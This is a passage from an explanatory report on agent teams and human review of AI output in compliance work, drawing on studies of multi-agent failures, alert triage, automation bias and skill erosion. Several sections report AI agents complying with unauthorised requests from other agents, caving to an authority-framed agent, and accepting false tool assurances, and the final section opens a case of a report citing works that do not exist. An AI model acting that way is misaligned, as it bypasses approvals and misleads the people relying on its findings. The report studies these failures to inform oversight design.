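Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most carefully controlled comparison of one agent with several. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, the same instructions and, by their account, the same total budget of computation. The nine models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. This table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the reported percentage changes:

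| Test | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that doesn't communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (junior analyst's tasks) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (system administration) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

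Across all the tests and types of team, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but that average includes an 81% improvement and a 70% decline. In Finance Agent, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, where the steps depend on one another, the coordinator assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory. A single agent could do both almost instantly, and the messages used up computation that the task needed.

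Some due-diligence work can be done in parallel, and some can't. Searching for Northmoor's lawsuits doesn't have to wait for the search for breaches, so gathering evidence should suit a team of agents. But somebody must first establish which company Northmoor is. If the two head offices belong to different firms, three agents working in parallel can all do good work on the wrong one. Whoever weighs the findings at the end also needs to see them all together, because a past breach is more worrying at a firm partly owned by a foreign state.

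The coordinator's most relevant benefit for this work was fewer omissions. A single agent failed to use a fact it had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for a coordinated team.

The study by Kim and colleagues is a better guide to which tasks suit a team than to what a team costs. It reports an overhead of 285% for a coordinated team and up to 515% for a more elaborate one, and describes this as extra tokens, which customers pay for. But the percentages exactly match the increase in the number of turns, from 7.2 to 27.7 for the coordinated team. The paper also reports that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as that team, which can't be true if, as it also says, both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often.

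*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared agent teams of different sizes building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total, which is what a company pays for, rose with every agent added.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, teams have become less useful as models have improved. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in two of the benchmarks. But in Workbench, where a single agent scored 63%, a team of agents that debated as equals reached 66%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The finding is still a reason to try a single agent first and measure how well it does, which takes little effort.

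In the study, teams of agents that didn't communicate amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures use the agents' logs to estimate the extra work that mistakes caused, rather than the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. It sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time, but they ran on models from the era of GPT-4o, so those rates are out of date. The types of failure are less dated. Some systems had a verifier that made only superficial checks, such as whether a program would compile.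 Two redesigns improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the failures in multi-round discussions among agents that ended in a wrong answer. A failure can have several labels, because causes can interact. The sample contains only discussions that failed, so it can't show how often agents caught a mistake in time.

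### Can one model check another?

A checking module usually reads notes from other modules, such as "no foreign ownership found", and those notes may be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice such errors. The models audited code for security flaws and were also given notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, but others gave a false assurance, such as that line 12 contained a safety check when it did not, or a false alarm that a check was missing when it was there. Reading the code was enough to expose any false note.

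With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws. With false assurances about the same code, it found 64%. Of seven other models, some released in mid-2026, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not cause similar losses. On code that programmers had already repaired, they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Some models resisted the false assurances only because they flagged nearly everything, and one of these cleared just 31% of the repaired code.

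In a supplier check, one module can fairly safely pass "possible foreign ownership" to another because the next module will probably look into it, but "no foreign ownership found" needs checking. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best such instruction gained 18 points in the first trial but failed when Liu and Gao repeated it on new code. Having the model verify each note in a separate call, and then showing it which notes had failed, recovered 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Verification also requires the original evidence. The models in the experiment had the code, but a checker that receives only a summary of Northmoor's ownership chart has nothing to verify the summary against.

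*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like triaging alerts at a bank. A model receives an alert from a company's computer network, searches the records, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from a simulated attack. The main model was GPT-4.1, which is now old.

The researchers first tried five ways of using a single model. The simplest did best but still missed 40% of the attack alerts. In two of the others, the model reviewed its own answer and introduced more errors than it fixed. One kind of review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The models also took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. With one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing,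 compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. A compliance tool would make the same mistake if it searched for lawsuits under a misspelt name and reported that there were none.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which separates the roles. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to an answer. A challenger sees the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and objects if it can. A judge then decides, and may close an alert only on positive evidence that it is harmless or after a thorough search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the single-model methods, and cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest method.

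It would be natural to credit the challenger and the judge, but a smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, suggests otherwise. The counts of errors below follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports:

| Roles in use | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
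| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full team. In the main test the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly withdrawing a false alarm, but it never recovered an attack that the investigator had dismissed. The large fall in missed attacks therefore probably came from a better investigator, which was instructed to treat a search with no results as inconclusive. Adding the other two roles cut false alarms by four in 300 alerts, which could be luck, and used more than five times as many tokens. A judge might still be worth paying for at a bank whose analysts close 11 false alerts for every real one, but it would be a mistake to buy one to catch more criminals.

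The test was also easier than it looks. A filter that escalated every alert from two particular detection rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attacks with no false alarms, and Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same simulated network. AIDA did nearly as well on a second network, where it caught 19 of 20 attacks. It missed the other because the investigator searched too narrowly, and the challenger and judge then accepted the incomplete evidence. The design did not compensate for a weak model. AIDA's F1 was 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B in every role, but 0.95 with Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of similar size.

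One model can check another's work, at least when it is given the original evidence but not the first model's reasoning, but it can't easily make up for a search that nobody ran.

Open discussion among agents is a riskier way to check. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the position of an agent presented as an authority. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'. A coordinator at the pump maker should not announce that Northmoor looks fine before asking the security agent for its view.

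### Handovers and responsibility

Reid and colleagues give an example of a bad handover. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, with no departure city or class of travel. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone asked the contractor.

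The same remedy would suit Northmoor. An ownership module could be required to pass on the company's legal name, registration number, each owner's share, the source and the date, and software could reject any record with a blank. Reid and colleagues rank such forms among the most valuable technical measures available, though this is their judgement, not a measurement. They also cite a study in which about a third of failures came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

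Forms record only what their designer decided in advance would matter, a drawback the report doesn't discuss at length. A yes/no field for "data breach in the past five years" has no room for the fact that Northmoor has since replaced its systems, which the reviewer needs to know to judge whether the breach still counts. A free-text field beside the fixed ones, with a link to the source page, would preserve some of what the form leaves out.

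Huang and colleagues also found that agents did worst under moderately ambiguous instructions. They followed clear assignments well and adapted well to very loose ones, but partial instructions created a conflict between their assigned role and the needs of the task. They then tended to carry on with their own part when they should have asked a question. For example, the instruction "check significant owners" sounds precise but leaves open whether a 22% stake in a parent company counts.

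When such a file goes wrong in a pipeline, staff can find the error by reading the output of each step until they reach the first bad one. Reid and colleagues warn that in a team of agents the reasoning is spread over many separate logs and messages, and there may be no complete record in one place. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for such teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that models used as judges disagreed about what had gone wrong.

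Automatic tracing can't yet reliably identify which agent caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how well models do this. In one system, they were right 53% of the time when the agent responsible processed data, but only 22% of the time when it searched the web, which is much of the work in due diligence. Data-processing failures tend to leave a clear trace, such as a crashed script.

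Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that each agent's log record both the messages it receives and how it interprets them. If the ownership agent passed on "22% state-owned parent" and the scoring agent recorded this as "Northmoor is 22% state-owned", a reviewer could then find the error in minutes. They also note that agents tend to treat any request from another agent as authorised. If the coordinator asks the payments agent to add Northmoor to the list of approved suppliers, the payments agent may comply even though nobody has signed the approval, so the software itself should check for the signature.

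Some of the agents may belong to another organisation. If Northmoor uses an agent to answer the pump maker's security questionnaire, Reid and colleagues would count it as part of the system, although the pump maker cannot inspect, replace, test or stop it. The person who signs the approval at the pump maker will still rely on the agent's answers, so the questionnaire should at least require a named Northmoor employee to confirm them.

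## Do people decide better with AI help?

Most of the tools described so far leave the final decision to a person, on the assumption that a person and a machine decide better together than either would alone. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, and the results depend on what they compare the pair with.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a reviewer at the pump maker works through 100 old supplier files whose outcomes the company knows. The reviewer alone gets 70 right, the tool alone gets 85, and the reviewer with the tool gets 80. The pair makes ten more correct decisions than the reviewer alone but five fewer than the tool alone, so whether it counts as a success depends on the comparison. The strictest comparison is with whichever of the two does better alone, which here is the tool. If the reviewer scored 85 and the tool 70, a pair that scored 80 would beat the tool but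 do worse than the reviewer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain over the person "augmentation" and a gain over both "synergy". They describe two experiments with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and one on identifying birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Against person | Against AI | Against the better |
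|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier files (invented) | 70% | 85% | 80% | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| Supplier files, scores swapped (invented) | 85% | 70% | 80% | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

A vendor that tested its product on the hotel reviews could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 points without telling customers that people had made the AI's answers worse.

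The comparison with AI alone is also a version of the test for displacement, because a script that accepts every recommendation would score the same as the tool. In the first row, the reviewer affects decisions, perhaps by correcting five of the tool's 15 mistakes and overturning ten of its correct answers, but the script would have scored higher. However, this score treats all errors as equally bad. With the values from the Northmoor example, stopping five bad suppliers would save €4.5 million and refusing ten sound ones would cost €1 million, so the reviewer might be well worth keeping.

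### Checking court filings with an assistant

A default judgment is a court's ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff have to check whether the company that bought the debt has filed what California law requires. They have about four minutes a case. The work closely resembles compliance, since staff check some 55 pages of documents against a list of legal requirements and then accept or reject the filing.

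In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the plaintiff. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the amount should have been lower, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, now an old model. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages and copies out quotations and tables. Software discards any that it cannot find in the original filings before the model writes a recommendation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the page.

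Sixty-six law students took part in the experiment. After 80 minutes of training, they worked either with or without the assistant. Each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the filings satisfied seven requirements. The analysis covers 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it, or 1,428 decisions on each side. (Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

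Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. The counts below follow from Worledge and colleagues' figures for each requirement. The last row shows the result of marking every requirement as satisfied without reading anything.

| | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Defects caught, of 89 | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 167 | 88.3% | 67 | 145 |
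| Assistant alone | 106 | 92.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Students with assistant | 91 | 93.6% | 75 | 77 |
| Approving everything | 89 | 93.8% | 0 | 0 |

Students working with the assistant clearly did better than students working alone. They also did better than the assistant alone, but only by about one point, and Worledge and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant.

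Approving everything gives the best accuracy in the table because defects are rare, so the last two columns are more informative. With the assistant, students caught eight more defects and wrongly rejected 68 fewer sound items, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms save time and are fairer to plaintiffs, but the court's main problem was unnoticed defects. In 11 of the reviews, the case had a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Students with the assistant rejected nine of these, and students without it rejected eight.

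Worledge and colleagues report that students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, although they followed some wrong recommendations on items that unaided students got right. They also rejected some correct recommendations. If they followed fewer than half of the 106 wrong recommendations, at most 52 of their 91 errors came from trusting the assistant too much, and at least 39 came from overruling it when it was right.

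The assistant helped most with requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact. Errors about the date of the last payment, the balance and the debtor's address fell by between 47% and 62%, and checking each item took roughly a third less time, since it is quicker to check a fact than to find it. Tracing the chain of companies that had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and neither the gain in accuracy nor the gain in speed was statistically significant for that task.

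The students' results may not apply to court staff. The students had a checklist and more than twice the usual time, and they were far more willing to reject a case than the court was. The court rejected none of the 92 cases that the researchers had sampled at the point when plaintiffs requested a judgment, although six had major defects. A tired clerk with four minutes might benefit more from the assistant than the students did, or might accept its recommendations without checking them. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court.

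### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

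The same group, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), has since published a larger analysis of generative AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. The pattern was the same as in the earlier analysis, though almost none of the studies overlap. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results, or 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so most research in this field can't show whether adding a person improved the AI's results or made them worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have made mistakes that a second AI model also missed.

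The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer. The hotel and bird experiments fit this explanation. For compliance, it implies that as tools overtake reviewers at a task, the reviewers' corrections become more likely to do harm. A company that measured the value of its human check in 2024 would need to measure it again with a 2026 model.

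The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed a performance loss when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) but not when creating text or images, for example (g = 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). Deciding whether to approve a supplier or close an alert is a choice among options, while redrafting a policy clause is closer to creating something.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. By 2026 there was more evidence on dividing the work this way, and it was associated with better results on both comparisons. This supports having software find Northmoor's lawsuits and a person decide whether they matter, instead of having both produce a verdict. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with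 divided work may also have differed in other ways.

### Accountants at work

Field evidence is much scarcer. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) set out to measure whether generative AI affects the quality of financial reports, how much time it saves and how it changes accountants' careers. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used an AI accounting product. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week.

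That figure compares the amount of work done by accountants with and without AI. It doesn't measure whether the accounts were right or how the software would have done alone. People who adopt a new tool early may also differ from those who don't.

According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of Xie and Choi's results, senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept its output even when it carried a warning. The researchers are more careful in remarks quoted by CFO Dive, saying that less experienced accountants "may" rely on the AI when its confidence is low, or else use it too little. Either way, juniors gained less. This is a problem for any firm that gives routine checks to its newest staff and assumes that a warning label will make up for their inexperience.

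### Who follows wrong advice?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers on a task similar to due-diligence work. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They scored each worker on seven of the tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

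In one study of workers checking figures suggested by an AI, half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. That is accurate, but the extra work also made the second group less likely to reject correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was no lower than the first group's, and by one measure it was slightly higher (68% against 66%).

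Many compliance forms have the same imbalance. If approving Northmoor takes one click and refusing it takes a two-page memo, the form discourages refusal. Asking for a short written reason in both cases would reduce the difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. Of the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics were more accurate and the enthusiasts missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was only £0.75. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

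The kind of error made the largest difference to whether workers caught it. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. More effort or scepticism would not have helped much with that table. Beck and colleagues think the workers were already trying hard.

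Training might help people resist wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were roughly 18% and 8%.

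The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Following advice is sensible for someone who is guessing. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the study can't isolate the effect of military training.

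The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure looks inflated because the analysis seems to include people who already agreed with the AI, and they weren't rejecting its advice when they kept their answers. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, close to the total of about 1,560 trials with AI advice expected from 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with advice given in four of the nine conditions.

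Experts working in their own field seem to do better with AI help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. Five of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. A few studies of experts doing realistic work did find some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers about a dozen studies that differed in many ways.

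Expertise does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to overturn judgements they had got right alone, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

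### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which may reflect better explanations from newer models. In the experiments on fraud analysts described earlier, explanations did not reliably help.

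An explanation that lets a reviewer check the answer is probably more useful than one that only makes the answer sound reasonable. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while pointers to relevant evidence helped them catch mistakes. So they built their assistant around citations. But every student who had the assistant also had the citations, so their experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

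Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a different kind of explanation on 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The explanation was a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Their accuracy was about 60% whether they worked alone, with the AI, or with the AI and the chart.

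This null result is weak evidence against explanations in general. By design, the AI's advice was right exactly half the time and the charts were generated at random, so no chart could help anyone tell good advice from bad. Agreement is also a crude measure of reliance, because it doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

The paper's main claim, that the charts made decisions fairer, is also doubtful. Participants made eight decisions alone and 32 with the charts, and the gap between two groups' scores tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. If participants were right 60% of the time about both ethnic groups, chance alone would produce an average accuracy gap of about 28 points over eight decisions and 14 over 32. The study found gaps of 27 and 11 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions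 would not matter, but the gaps they found are close enough to those expected by chance to cast doubt on that conclusion.

Showing the AI's confidence has had mixed results. It had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the junior accountants seem to have made little use of it. The West Point cadets did respond to a related cue, how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. For the public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A confidence score seems to help people who know what to do when it is low. If the pump maker's tool reports only 60% confidence about who owns Northmoor, the screen should probably also tell a new reviewer to open the ownership chart.

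A tool can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a 2025 study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In a supplier check, a false negative is a bad supplier that passes, which is usually the more expensive mistake.

The remaining remedy is for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which this led to more accurate decisions and more appropriate use of the AI. Bad advice can still mislead people who do this. Everyone in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer first, but the public still switched to the wrong one in nearly a fifth of the trials with bad advice. Reviewers also lose much of the time the AI would save, since reaching a view on Northmoor unaided means reading the 300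 pages. A quicker version would let the tool find and cite the facts but hide its recommendation until the reviewer has written down a decision.

### What an afternoon's experiment can't show

The law students used their assistant for one session, but a compliance officer may use one every day for years, and the effect could grow or disappear in that time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

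They divide the total effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is what the tool does for a first-time user. The habituation effect is the difference between that person and a long-term user. Suppose an assistant raises a new user's accuracy by five points, but after a year users check its output so little that habituation lowers their accuracy by seven. The total effect is a loss of two points, but a one-day trial would still show a gain of five. Habits can change that fast, since ComplianceNLP's analysts sharply reduced their checking within four months.

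Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that can separate these effects. A bank with 60 analysts could give some of them the tool from January, some from later dates and some not at all. In June, it would compare analysts who had used the tool for five months with those starting that week, and both groups with those who had never had it. It would also test for lost skill by withdrawing the tool from a few experienced users and comparing them with analysts who had always worked without it. Each comparison uses only some of the analysts, so a small compliance team would learn little.

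In most of the experiments, the AI also made errors far more often than a good tool would. It was wrong in four of the seven emissions tables that counted and in half of the parole cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. These experiments may therefore understate how often people at work would follow a bad recommendation.

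More importantly, accuracy scores can't show how AI affects judgement. Researchers can mark answers right or wrong only on tasks with a known answer, such as the date of a payment or the type of an aircraft, and those tasks test search and prediction. There is no known answer to whether a four-year-old breach should still count against Northmoor. A company could still test AI's influence on such decisions by giving several reviewers the same facts about a supplier, half with a recommendation to approve and half with a recommendation to refuse. If most reviewers followed whichever recommendation they received, it would be determining their decisions in place of their own weighing of the facts.

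## How does a human check become empty, and how can this be detected?

A human check that works well at first can become empty later. Reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the tool, or keep the skill but stop looking at the evidence. The organisation may also remove the check, or keep it but give reviewers too little time or authority to change a decision. These problems need different remedies. For example, training won't help an expert who has only four minutes to review a file.

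### Losing the skill to disagree

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how accountants at one firm forgot part of their job. The firm, which the paper gives the pseudonym AccComp, is in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers went there to study automation in general and discovered the loss by accident, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to work without a program the firm had dropped. The researchers eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people.

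The work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years (depreciation). In AccComp's country, depreciation in the accounts can differ from depreciation in the tax return, and accountants have to track the difference. If a machine's depreciation is €10,000 a year in the accounts and €15,000 in the tax return, the gap reaches €20,000 after four years. An unrecorded gap is hard to trace later. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

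In 2008, AccComp bought a program that only required accountants to enter the purchase prices and choose the depreciation methods. The program calculated the rest, produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants said it did the job impeccably.

AccComp took some sensible precautions. The program provided explanations of its calculations, and one accountant attended outside training and taught the others. But the others stopped examining the reports, though they were still legally responsible for them. They rarely opened the explanations. One recalled tuning out during the internal training, and another copied the program's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office.

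In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted one platform for everything. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the accountant who had kept up with the rules soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old program had always done this, and some accountants had not known it was necessary. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

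The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied the law, wrote manuals, attended training that was now compulsory, and worked backwards from old client files to see how the program had calculated its figures. Their skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. A reliable program makes a tedious task easier, so staff relax and pay less attention to the task. Their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do without the program, and they rely on it more. Managers see good results and have no reason to enforce training. While the program keeps working, none of this produces an error that would warn anyone.

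The evidence comes from one firm and mostly from people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, and those who wanted the program back had a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. The case also doesn't show that buying the program was a mistake, since AccComp got seven years of good reports and saved a lot of time. The serious mistake was removing it without finding out what staff could no longer do. A compliance team could face the same problem if a vendor withdraws its product, or if a new law takes effect before the tool covers it. AccComp's program was almost always right, so its accountants needed their skill only when it was gone. A team that uses a language model has a more immediate problem, because the model makes mistakes while it is in use and reviewers need the skill to catch them every day.

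### How do juniors learn the work?

Two of AccComp's accountants had joined the department around the time it started using the program. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points that their older colleague knew. A junior reviewer who starts at the pump maker today, with AI reading the routine files, could also fail to learn the finer points of the work.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments on this problem. In one, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), professional software engineers learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Using screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin linked the lower scores to engineers who delegated the work to the AI, while those who engaged with it kept more of what they learned. But the engineers chose how to use the AI,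 so the keener learners may have chosen the better way. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. This decline occurred mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could ask for AI help in the middle phase. Those who asked went on to solve 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI held people back. The more important finding for a manager is that people's results with AI overstated what they could do without it. Good AI-assisted files are therefore poor evidence that a junior could catch the AI's mistakes.

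AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised the test scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and the estimated effect fell to 0.15 standard deviations when those who admitted it were excluded. According to the review, the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

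*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Most users improved more slowly the more their practice fitted a pattern associated with AI, but this was not true of users linked to two elite competitions. The paper attributes the exception to the skill needed to qualify for these competitions, which screens out people who use AI to avoid practising but not those who use it to practise better. Two juniors might differ in the same way yet produce equally good files, and testing them without AI would help to tell them apart.

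All these studies deal with coding, puzzles and coursework, which differ from compliance because people find out quickly whether they were right. A junior who approves Northmoor may wait years to find out, and one who refuses it may never know. That makes old files with known outcomes valuable for training. The pump maker could have juniors decide such files without the tool, then compare their reasons with the tool's and with what happened. If a junior handles 200 files a year and works through another 20 this way, at six hours each, the practice takes 120 hours, or about three working weeks. That is a lot of time, and a company that counts only this year's savings from AI will be tempted to skip the practice.

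### Keeping the skill but not looking

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte was to check whether the system's computer code followed the law and the department's policies. Its report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

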